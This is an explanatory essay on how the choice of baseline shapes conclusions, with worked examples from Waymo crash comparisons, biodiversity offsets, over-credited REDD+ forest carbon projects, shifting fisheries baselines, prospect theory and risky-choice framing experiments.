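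This can make a large difference to the human baseline for injury crashes. The institute puts the human rate at 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.27 in San Francisco, while Waymo puts it at 1.95 and 6.71. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the reported rate by 0.68. The same adjustment raises the institute's Phoenix figure to 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's, but raises its San Francisco figure only to 1.87. Most of the San Francisco gap must therefore have another cause, and the obvious candidate is where the miles were driven. Although both baselines are for drivers in the same city, Waymo has 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by the institute's figures and 90% fewer by its own.

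A comparison with all drivers also includes old cars without modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Newer cars improve the human baseline, but not by enough to matter much here.

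The most demanding human baseline is a driver who is sober and watching the road. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive driving, so it measures how people actually drive, not how well they could. No crash rate exists for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Suppose, for illustration, that bad driving accounts for half of the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles. If it takes up 5% of the miles, the remaining driving has 2.1 crashes per million miles, and if it takes up 25%, the remaining driving has 2.7. Waymo's crash rate would be 40% lower than the attentive drivers' rate in the first case and 53% lower in the second.

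In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler, Arizona. They then simulated the crashes with either Waymo's system or a model of an attentive, unimpaired human in place of the driver who had to respond to somebody else's dangerous move.

| In 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo | Attentive human model |
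|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |
| Serious-injury risk remaining | 7% | 16% |

Waymo still does better, but its lead is now two collisions in sixteen simulations from one city. Its remaining risk of serious injury is less than half as high, which is more impressive. The test covers only how a driver responds once another road user has created the danger, so it can't show whether Waymo is better than an attentive person at avoiding dangerous situations in the first place.

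The attentive driver is also partly Waymo's own creation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company sets how strict the comparison is by choosing the model's response time, much like choosing a faster or slower percentile of human drivers. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a more realistic model, developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. A regulator relying on such a model could fix the response time before any company ran the test.

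There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the people now driving on the same kinds of streets, but weaker evidence that they crash less often than a careful driver would. Neither result applies to other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. Jonathan Adkins, who runs the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected these cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes thousands of deaths. When a city is deciding whether to allow more of these cars, that is a good argument for comparing them with the drivers they would replace, including drunk ones. But if most of the passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, the city should compare robotaxis with buses.

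*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal by the safety researcher Koopman and colleagues that courts judge a driverless car's liability by what an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have done. Under that standard, a company whose cars crash 68% less often than average could still be liable for a crash that a careful person would have avoided.

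## Uncertain, disputed and manipulated baselines

The human crash rate used as a baseline for robotaxis depends partly on a guess about how many crashes go unreported. A no-action projection is even less certain, because nobody will ever see the future it describes. Subtracting such a baseline from a forecast gives a difference that contains the errors of both.

Statisticians describe the likely size of an estimate's error by its standard deviation (SD), and the square of that is the variance. For a forecast *V* and a baseline *B*,

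Var(*V* − *B*) = Var(*V*) + Var(*B*) − 2ρ × SD(*V*) × SD(*B*)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and close to 1 if one forecast is nearly always too high when the other is.

Suppose the engineers' forecasts of 60 deaths with the road plan and 55 without it each have a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 = 200, so its standard deviation is 14.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 200 − 180 = 20 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The last column of the table assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

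| Baseline | Predicted difference | SD of the difference | Chance that deaths with the plan are below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action, independent errors | +5 | 14.1 | 36% |
| No action, errors correlated at 0.9 | +5 | 4.5 | 13% |
| Today's count of 80 | −20 | 10 | 98% |

The errors in the two forecasts are correlated because the forecasts share assumptions. If traffic grows faster than the engineers expect, more people will die than they forecast, with or without the plan, and most of the error cancels when they subtract one forecast from the other. This requires both forecasts to use the same assumptions, so the errors may not cancel if a city takes one forecast from its transport department and the other from a university.

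Using today's figure as the baseline gives by far the most certain result, because an official count has little error of its own. But that result is only about whether deaths will fall from today's level, and the city can be 98% sure that they will without knowing whether the plan will help.

### Break-even baselines

The break-even baseline is the value at which a conclusion changes. For the claim that the road plan reduces deaths, it is 60 deaths a year. If the city will build the road only if it prevents at least 10 deaths a year, the break-even baseline is 70. People who disagree about the baseline can still use this number. For example, someone who expects 40 deaths a year without the plan and someone who expects 58 would both conclude that the plan increases deaths, because both estimates are below 60.

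A stricter test is whether a conclusion holds under every defensible baseline, meaning every one supported by evidence that doesn't depend on liking the result. If the defensible projections run from 48 to 58, the plan fails on all of them, but if they run from 48 to 65, the engineers should report that the sign of the effect is in doubt. The Affordable Clean Energy rule did not pass this test, since it looked harmful with the Clean Power Plan in the baseline and beneficial without it.

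Because the errors in the two forecasts are correlated at 0.9, the forecast for the plan should move when the baseline does. The break-even figure of 60 is too low because it holds the plan's forecast fixed. Evidence that doing nothing would lead to 65 deaths rather than 55 should also raise the forecast for the plan from 60 to about 69, which leaves the plan 4 deaths worse. On these assumptions, the two forecasts are equal only at 105 deaths. To test how fragile their conclusion is, engineers should therefore change an assumption, such as traffic growth, and recalculate both forecasts.

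### No net loss of what?

People would still disagree about some baselines even if forecasts were perfect, because they want to compare the result with different things. Biodiversity-offset schemes require developers who destroy natural habitat to make up for it by protecting or restoring habitat elsewhere. The usual aim is "no net loss", but the rules don't always specify whether a loss means less habitat than there is now or less than there would have been otherwise.

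Suppose a developer builds on 100 hectares of grassland and pays to protect another 100 hectares nearby. Protection stops any decline but doesn't speed up growth.

| What unprotected grassland does over 20 years | Grassland left | Compared with the 200 hectares at the start | Compared with no development and no offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by half | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Stays the same | 100 | −100 | −100 |
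| Doubles | 200 | 0 | −200 |

The scheme achieves no net loss only against the counterfactual in the shrinking region, and only against the starting state in the growing region, where natural growth on the protected site hides the loss of the other site.

Bull, Gordon and colleagues, in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, found the same pattern for biodiversity offsets in a general mathematical model and a simulation of native grassland around Melbourne. Offsets were less likely to succeed where biodiversity was declining if success was measured against a fixed historical baseline. When it was measured against a counterfactual without development, offsets could succeed only where biodiversity was declining, and preventing the development was better everywhere else. Offsets sometimes achieved no net loss across the two sites involved, but never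 across the whole region. Uncertainty about whether developers would comply affected success more than uncertainty about the underlying trend.

A counterfactual of steep decline benefits developers, because they get more credit for protecting a site that is expected to lose more habitat. If a regulator assumes that unprotected grassland will shrink by half when it would really shrink by a tenth, the scheme in the table appears to break even but loses 80 hectares. A comparison of six offset policies in five Australian states found that, in most of the states, regulators assumed a rate of habitat loss substantially different from one that researchers had based on recent deforestation.

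### Adding up the disagreements

*Reconciling multiple counterfactuals when evaluating biodiversity conservation impact in social-ecological systems* (Bull, Strange and colleagues, 2020) discusses that Australian comparison as one case of a general problem. Another of its examples is the target that governments set in 2010 to protect a tenth of coastal and marine areas by 2020. One observer extends the earlier growth of protected areas in a straight line, sees that the real total rose above that line, and credits the target. Another fits an exponential curve to the same data over the whole period and concludes that the target changed nothing.

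Bull and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct counterfactual, so an evaluation should record the ones that all the parties assume. They propose a measure called the sum of perceived differences. If party *i* assumes the counterfactual *c*ᵢ, the measure is

sum of |*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ| over every pair of parties

Since everyone agrees on what happened, any gap between their estimates of the effect equals the gap between their counterfactuals. If these gaps sum to zero, all the parties see the same effect. The researchers think it is better to reduce the sum, for example through structured discussions.

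The measure is designed to treat implausible counterfactuals the same as plausible ones. Suppose three parties to the road dispute expect 50, 55 and 60 deaths if the city does nothing. The differences between each pair add up to 5 + 5 + 10 = 20. If the third party claims to expect 90 instead, the sum rises to 5 + 35 + 40 = 80. With three parties, the sum is always twice the distance between the highest and lowest assumptions, so the middle one doesn't affect it. With five, the highest and lowest each count four times, the next two each count twice and the middle one still doesn't count. Bull and colleagues use five counterfactuals in an example about saiga antelope in Uzbekistan, including one in which the local population dies out. No assumption could be lower, so it gets one of the two largest weights whether or not anyone holds it.

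The sum doesn't estimate what a policy achieved, so an extreme assumption can't directly distort such an estimate. It can make the policy look much more disputed, though, which is useful to an opponent. An extreme assumption is more dangerous if a committee averages the baselines as a compromise, which Bull and colleagues don't propose. If the baselines are 50, 55 and 60 deaths, the average is 55 and the road plan is 5 deaths worse. Changing the 60 to 90 raises the average to 65, which makes the plan 5 deaths better. The median is 55 in both cases.

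A low sum isn't reassuring either, because the parties may agree on a wrong baseline. Bull and colleagues respond to the worry about plausibility by saying that their approach makes everyone's assumptions visible and so open to argument. That is useful, but a list of the assumptions and the reasons for them would do the same without the sum.

### Paying for the difference

An opponent who exaggerates a baseline may win an argument, but a seller who is paid by the distance from one can make money. Forest carbon credits work this way. A project protects a forest that people might otherwise have cleared, and sells one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that it has supposedly kept out of the air:

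credits = (baseline deforestation − observed deforestation) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

Suppose people would clear 200 hectares of forest without the project and 150 with it, and that each hectare holds the equivalent of 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The project's actual effect justifies 50 × 400 = 20,000 credits. If its official baseline is 500 hectares, it can sell 350 × 400 = 140,000. Raising the baseline by another 100 hectares would bring in as much money as saving another 100 hectares of forest, at a much lower cost.

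Buyers have little reason to object to a worthless credit, because it comes with the same certificate as a good one and may well cost less. The harm falls on everybody else, because the company that buys it may emit a tonne that nothing has offset.

Baselines can be too high even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose 200 hectares of each forest would be cleared without a project, and forecasters are equally likely to predict 100 or 300. Developers who expect to limit clearing to 150 hectares would have no credits to sell with a baseline of 100, so the only projects that go ahead are those with a baseline of 300.

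### What the forest projects achieved

These projects are known as REDD+, from "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". Many developers set their baselines by extending past deforestation into the future, and the baselines typically stayed fixed for ten years. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) checked such forecasts against what happened afterwards. For each of 26 project sites in six countries, they combined a few areas without a project into a "synthetic control", weighted so that its deforestation matched the site's before the project began, and then tracked deforestation in both. A fall in beef prices or a new law that slows clearing everywhere also slows it in the control, so the project gets no credit for it.

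The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that only eight of the 26 sites showed any evidence of reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough information for the researchers to check their credits. Sven Wunder, one of the researchers, wrote for the forestry research centre CIFOR that those projects expected to produce 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 5.4 million (6.1%) probably represented real reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million by November 2021.

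West and colleagues suggest three causes, which can operate together: developers relied on alarming past trends, they didn't update their baselines, and some may have inflated them to sell more credits. An earlier study of the Brazilian Amazon shows how a forecast can fail without any cheating. Developers based their forecasts on the high deforestation rates from before 2004. The government then cracked down on clearing, which fell sharply, so the projects appeared to have caused a decline that was due to public policy. Wunder adds that developers sited many projects in forests far from roads and markets, which few people were likely to clear anyway.

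An early version of the study had led The Guardian and others to report in January 2023 that many offsets were "worthless", according to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). When the final version came out that August, the organisation that had certified the projects published a reply, Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). Its main objections were these:

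- The study covered only about a quarter of the REDD+ projects registered with Verra.
- Some controls were hundreds of kilometres away, in a different kind of forest. Researchers compared projects on Colombia's Pacific side with places in the Amazon, and two projects had a single control area.
- The controls matched the sites on physical features such as slope and distance to towns, but not on farming practices or access to markets.
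- The satellite data on tree loss was unreliable for this purpose.
- Nobody can observe a counterfactual, and researchers who build synthetic controls make many choices that affect the answer.

The objection about distant controls is a good reason to doubt the result for a particular site. The last objection is true, but it applies equally to the developers' baselines, and the researchers didn't earn more by choosing a lower baseline.

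*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls to assess 52 projects in 12 countries. According to Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*, 21 of the 66 sites had significantly less deforestation than their controls, and real reductions backed 13.2% of the credits. About a third of the projects had baselines ten times as high as the researchers' own estimates.

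*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest synthesis so far. It combines six sets of evaluations, including those by West and by Tang, so it isn't independent of them. Across 44 projects, developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, so about 9% of it was real. The 95% range for that ratio is wide, from 5.4 to 26.5. The nine projects that issued the most credits account for much of the excess, and without them the ratio is about 4. Three projects had claimed too little.

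Swinfield and colleagues also report that 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation. This is a much higher proportion than eight of 26 sites, mostly because of how successes were counted. The 36 include every project whose average estimate showed a reduction, but only 12 of those estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero. Julia Jones, one of the researchers, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects". A project can protect a forest and still sell far too many credits for it.

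The synthesis also tested the complaint about satellite data. In 36 project areas, a European Union dataset showed a median loss of 0.26% of the forest a year, while the developers' measurements showed 0.17%, so the public data had not missed clearing that the developers had measured. The test covers only the project areas, because developers rarely published rates for their comparison areas, and West and colleagues had used a different dataset. Carbon Pulse's *Over-crediting in REDD+ not driven by “unobserved” variables* (2026) reports research finding that the local conditions the controls leave out are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

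For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues could trace the steps from the evaluators' estimate to the developers' claim by replacing one component at a time. A reference area is the unprotected land that a developer chose to predict what would happen to the project's forest.

| Ingredient replaced | Median avoided deforestation, % of forest a year |
|---|---|
| None (independent estimate) | 0.18 |
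| Forest loss inside the project, as developers measured it | 0.20 |
| Matched controls, with developers' reference areas | 0.64 |
| Forest loss in the reference areas, as developers would probably have measured it | 0.35 |
| Observed loss, with developers' forecasts (the certified claim) | 0.95 |

The choice of reference area and the forecasting both raised the claim, while the developers' satellite methods lowered it. How much each contributed is uncertain, because the sample is small and the researchers had to infer one of the figures. But they could see what was wrong with the reference areas. One project in Peru was an average of 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest health care, the researchers' measure of remoteness. Its reference area was only 13.8 hours away and had already lost far more of its trees.

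### Taking the baseline away from the seller

In November 2023 Verra released new rules, called VM0048. Independent data providers now map the risk of deforestation across a whole country or state, estimate the total clearing to expect, and assign each project a share of it. Developers can no longer raise their baselines by choosing a different reference area. Baselines now last six years.

Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) estimates that 15 Brazilian projects would issue about 40% fewer credits under these rules, and a few of them at least 90% fewer. Calyx sells ratings of carbon credits, so it has an interest in the market's recovery. Even if the estimate is right, a 40% cut may not be enough. If a typical project had claimed four times as many credits as it should have, it would still claim 2.4 times as many after the cut, although Calyx's 15 projects may not be typical.

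No project had issued credits under VM0048 when Calyx wrote in April 2026. All 97 existing projects of this type have to switch, but some asked for verification early enough to use their old baselines once more. Calyx expected none of four such requests in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia to use the new maps. Developers still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and measure their own forest loss. Verra's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists additional final maps for Colombia, Cambodia and part of the Democratic Republic of Congo.

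Swinfield and colleagues welcome the independent mapping but object that the baseline is still a forecast from past averages. Where nobody has intervened, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. Those errors would cancel out if regions joined at random. But a government that expects clearing to fall has the most to gain from joining, so the regions that take part may be those with inflated baselines. This matters more as more governments run their own schemes. Verra's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced that a scheme in the province of Misiones was the first government-led one to qualify under Verra's framework for whole regions.

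The researchers' preferred solution is to issue credits only after comparing a project with matched forests over the same years. A similar approach already exists for managed forests in the United States, where foresters monitor a large national set of plots. In December 2025, Verra issued 18,326 credits to a project in the Appalachians whose baseline changes with data from those plots (Verra, 2025).

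This is consistent with the advice to choose a comparison system before seeing the results, as long as the method for finding the baseline is fixed in advance and only the number comes later. Developers then can't pick a convenient control, but they also can't know how many credits they will be able to sell, which makes it harder to raise money. West and colleagues point out that somebody could damage the control forests to make a project look better. Keeping the forests' locations secret might prevent that, but would make the process less open.

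### Baselines that shift unnoticed

A baseline can also drift without anyone gaining from it. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes shrinks by a fifth during each of four successive careers. Each scientist sees a 20% decline, but over the whole period the stock falls by 59%, to about 410 tonnes. Risk can build up in the same way when companies compare each AI model only with the previous one.

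Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for the effect in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Compared with the youngest fishers, the oldest named five times as many species that had once been common but had become scarce, and had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best days. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common there.

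Interviews like these can't fully separate a shifting baseline from nostalgia, because old people may exaggerate their best catches. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues argued that researchers should report the syndrome only if independent records show a real change and people's perceptions fit those records. Photographs can supply such a record. Loren McClenachan measured the trophy fish in pictures of tourists at Key West, Florida, and estimated that their average weight was about 20 kilograms in the 1950s and 2.3 kilograms in 2007.

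The pictures can correct a young angler's idea of a big fish, but they don't settle how far back to set a conservation target. People had fished off Key West for generations before the first picture, so the stock was probably already depleted in the 1950s.

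## How a reference point changes preferences

An angler who lands a 5-kilogram fish at Key West today will probably be delighted, but in the 1950s, when trophy fish were much bigger, the same catch would have been a disappointment. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, a theory of choice that allows for reactions like these. It assumes that people care about gains and losses from a reference point, whereas expected utility, the standard theory in economics, assumed that they care about where they end up, such as their total wealth.

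### The value function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated a formula for how much a gain or loss matters to the person who experiences it:

*v*(*x*) = *x*⁰·⁸⁸ if *x* is zero or more

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)⁰·⁸⁸ if *x* is below zero

Here *x* is the outcome minus the reference point, and *v*(*x*) is its subjective value. The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional dollar count for a little less than the one before. The loss weight makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Both numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between imaginary gambles and sure amounts of money.

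Suppose an employer offers a salary of $50,000 to three people who had expected different amounts.

| Expected salary | *x* | Value of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | +10,000 | +3,311 |
| $50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $60,000 | −10,000 | −7,450 |

The values are meaningful only relative to one another, not as dollar amounts. The person who expected $60,000 feels disappointment 2.25 times as strong as the pleasure felt by the person who expected $40,000.

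If the employer then adds $10,000 to each offer, the value rises by 7,450 for the person who expected $60,000, because the raise removes the whole loss. For the person who expected $40,000 it rises by only 2,783. The formula therefore predicts that the same raise matters 2.7 times as much to one as to the other. (The students mostly considered sums of a few hundred dollars, so applying their numbers to salaries is a stretch.)

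### Caution over gains and risk-taking over losses

Diminishing sensitivity means that a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) give the example that the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120. By the 1992 formula, the two differences are worth 6.4 and 5.0.

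People tend to be cautious about outcomes they see as gains from a reference point and willing to gamble over those they see as losses. For example, they tend to prefer a sure $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing, but when the same amounts are losses, they tend to prefer the gamble to a sure loss of $100.

| | Sure amount | Even chance of double or nothing | Better by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
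| Gain of $100 | 57.5 | ½ × 105.9 = 53.0 | Sure amount |
| Loss of $100 | −129.5 | ½ × −238.3 = −119.1 | Gamble |

Gaining a second $100 adds less pleasure than gaining the first, so it isn't worth risking the first $100 to get the second. Losing a second $100 also adds less pain than losing the first, so it is worth risking the second loss for a chance to lose nothing.

Loss aversion does not cause this switch, because the weight of 2.25 multiplies both options in the bottom row. It matters when a single gamble could bring either a gain or a loss. In the 1992 experiment, the median student would accept a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the gamble also offered a 50% chance of winning at least $202. The exponent and the loss weight alone would imply $251, so the formula only approximates the students' choices.

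Moving the reference point can also make a bad bet attractive. Tversky and Kahneman describe a person at a racetrack who has lost $140 and is considering a last $10 bet to win $140. If the reference point is the money the person has now, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10, and by the formula it is worth taking only if the horse has at least an 18% chance of winning. If the reference point is the money the person had that morning, going home means a loss of $140, while the bet leads either to a loss of $150 or to breaking even. A 5.9% chance is then enough, even though the bet loses money on average if the chance is below 6.7%. Consistent with this, bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

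These calculations use the stated probabilities. Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which exaggerate small chances and understate moderate and large ones. The students in the 1992 experiment valued chances of winning or losing $100 as follows, with each gamble's average result in brackets.

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | $14 ($5) | $78 ($95) |
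| Losing $100 | −$8 (−$5) | −$84 (−$95) |

The right-hand column shows the familiar pattern of caution over gains and risk-taking over losses. With small chances the pattern reverses. The students preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $10, and they would have paid more than $5 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100. These preferences would help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

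Caution over gains and risk-taking over losses can cost money when people face two choices at once. In another experiment from the 1981 paper, 150 people made both of these decisions:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people took the sure gain (84%) and gambled on the loss (87%), and 73% did both. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% made the opposite choices, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two combinations with the amounts already added up, all of them chose the better one.

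### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration of a framing effect also comes from the 1981 paper. Students in the United States and Canada read that the US was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read how many people would be saved, and another read how many would die.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
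| "Saved" (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: **72%** | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will: **28%** |
| "Die" (155 people) | 400 people will die: **22%** | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will: **78%** |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so each column describes the same programme in different words. On average, 200 people survive under each of the four descriptions.

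Prospect theory explains the result by a change of reference point. Counting the people saved encourages readers to start from the no-action projection, in which all 600 die, so every survivor is a gain. Counting deaths encourages them to start from the world before the outbreak, so every death is a loss. Applying the 1992 numbers to lives instead of dollars gives the sure option a value of 106 and the gamble 93 in the "saved" version, and −439 and −418 in the "die" version. Any exponent between 0 and 1 gives these same rankings.

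In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023), the psychologist Anton Kühberger complains that researchers rarely discuss the roughly one in four people in each group who chose against the prediction. Since each person saw only one version, the experiment can't identify who would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently after reading the other version, because 72% chose the sure option in one version and only 22% in the other. These figures don't show whether switching would have been a mistake.

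### Replication in 19 countries

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated choices from the original 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums of money adjusted to local currencies. The results replicated for 94% of the items in the combined data and 81% in separate tests within each country. Most of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

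The researchers also looked at 13 pairs of choices that test particular predictions of the theory, and 12 of them replicated. The exception tested whether preferences reverse when gains become losses. Most people had no clear preference between those gambles in either version, so there was little to reverse. Still, this reversal was the least reliable of the six predictions the researchers tested. It held in 73% of the tests across countries, while the other five held in every country.

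This is good evidence that the 1979 results weren't limited to a few universities. It is weaker evidence about the disease problem, which wasn't among the choices, and it doesn't measure how much more weight people give to losses than to gains.

### How much more do losses weigh?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of the loss weight from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955 (95% range 1.820 to 2.102). This is a little below the 2.25 estimated for students in the original study, but it supports the usual summary that losses count for about twice as much as gains.

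Other reviews found less loss aversion. In 2018 Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart analysed a much narrower set of studies, in which people chose between gambles that mixed gains and losses, and estimated a coefficient of 1.31. According to *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022), only 6 of the 19 studies in that analysis found significant loss aversion. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites a 2014 review of how consumers choose between brands, which estimated 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the statistical model.

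For the person who expected $60,000, these weights imply the following values for a $50,000 salary, if the exponent stays at 0.88.

| Source of the loss weight | Loss weight | Value of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The 1992 students | 2.25 | −7,450 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | −6,474 |
| Brand choices | 1.49 to 1.73 | −4,934 to −5,729 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | −4,338 |

The person who expected $40,000 still values the salary at +3,311. Whichever weight is right, the offer is good news for that person and bad news for the other, but the bad news might be only a third stronger than the good news instead of more than twice as strong.

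Zeif and Yechiam think the gap between the reviews arises because the reviews cover different literatures and tasks and use different versions of the formula. They also argue that a popular way of measuring the loss weight exaggerates it. In one such test, people accept or reject coin tosses that each offer a $100 gain against a loss of $10, $25, $50 or $100. Three of the four losses are smaller than the gain, so anyone who rejects bets carelessly looks averse to losses. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that someone who answered at random would appear to have a loss weight of 3.47.

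Experiments suggest that the other bets in a list affect whether people accept a given bet. When an even chance of winning or losing $6 appeared in a list where most of the losses were smaller than $6, only 22.8% of people accepted it. When the losses in the list ran from $4 to $8, 50.7% accepted the same bet, and people weighted losses 0.92 times as much as gains on average. Perhaps a $6 loss looks large after a $2 loss but ordinary among losses of $4 to $8, in which case the list itself supplied a reference point. With larger sums, loss aversion returned even in the revised test, with a weight of 1.16 for average losses of $40 and 1.54 for amounts such as $100.

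Using the same weight for every loss is therefore probably a mistake. For a loss of a few dollars, the weight may be close to 1. For the larger losses that policies usually involve, the evidence supports a weight above 1 but doesn't settle whether it is nearer 1.3 or 2. An analyst who needs a weight could try both and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Options with half the information missing

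This uncertainty doesn't affect the prospect-theory explanation of the disease problem, because the loss weight cancels out there. A more serious objection is that the two versions don't give readers equivalent information. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who won't be, and "400 people will die" leaves out the 200 who survive, but both versions state the gamble's good and bad results. The sure option therefore sounds entirely good in one version and entirely bad in the other, while the gamble sounds mixed in both.

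Some readers may also take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, since doctors might save some of the others too, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On these readings, the sure option is better than the gamble in the "saved" version and worse in the "die" version, so someone who chooses the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second isn't contradicting themselves.

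One test is to tell people both halves of the outcome, for example that the sure option saves 200 of the 600 and fails to save the other 400. The framing effect disappeared in most earlier studies that did this, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants who read complete descriptions. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 906 people online and 521 students with every combination of good halves, bad halves and complete descriptions. Mismatched descriptions explained part of the effect, but a considerable effect remained when people in both groups received the same kind of information. Only 97 participants read fully complete descriptions, so the result for those descriptions was uncertain.

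In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, 477 of whom read complete descriptions. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often people chose the gamble.

| What the descriptions mention | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
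|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both halves of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| Only the good half of each option | 36.7% | 52.2% | 15.5 points |
| Only the bad half of each option | 20.9% | 29.6% | 8.7 points |

With complete descriptions, the effect is less than half its usual size in percentage points, but it is too large to attribute to chance. Of the nine comparisons in which the gain and loss versions mentioned the same halves, seven showed a significant effect. The wording also changed people's choices less than in 1981. Even with the standard loss wording, slightly more than half of the choices were for the sure option, so the majority preference didn't reverse.

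Leaving out information had a larger effect than switching between gains and losses. Using only gain wording, DeKay found that 11.3% chose the gamble with one pair of descriptions and 62.0% with another. In the original problem's numbers, the first pair set "200 people will be saved" against a two-thirds chance that nobody would be, and the second set "400 people will not be saved" against a one-third chance that everybody would be. A writer can therefore steer readers without changing the reference point, by choosing which half of each forecast to print.

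Prospect theory doesn't easily explain these results. In the theory, an outcome at the reference point has a value of zero, so deleting the words "and a two-thirds chance that no people will be saved" shouldn't make the gamble more attractive. In DeKay's experiment, people chose the gamble in 23.8% of cases with those words and 36.7% without them. In the loss version, removing the corresponding words about the chance that nobody would die lowered the share choosing the gamble from 47.5% to 29.6%. With both deletions, the usual framing effect disappeared.

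Fuzzy-trace theory explains this better. In this theory, people reduce the options to their gist, so in the gain version they compare "some people are saved" with "some people are saved or nobody is". The contrast between some and none makes the sure option look better, and deleting the "nobody" part removes that contrast. But the theory predicts no framing effect when the descriptions are complete, and DeKay found one.

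DeKay's own explanation is that people respond to how good or bad each description sounds, and that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "nobody will be saved". A model based on this assumption left no significant framing effect unexplained. DeKay hadn't preregistered the model, which is a reason for caution, but it also did best on the 2024 data, using a setting estimated from the new experiment.

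### The order in which reasons come to mind

According to query theory, after people read a description and before they choose, they ask themselves a series of questions, such as "why choose the sure option?" and then "why choose the gamble?" The reasons that come to mind first make it harder to think of reasons for the other option, so whichever option people consider first has an advantage. In earlier experiments, people tended to think first of reasons for keeping the status quo.

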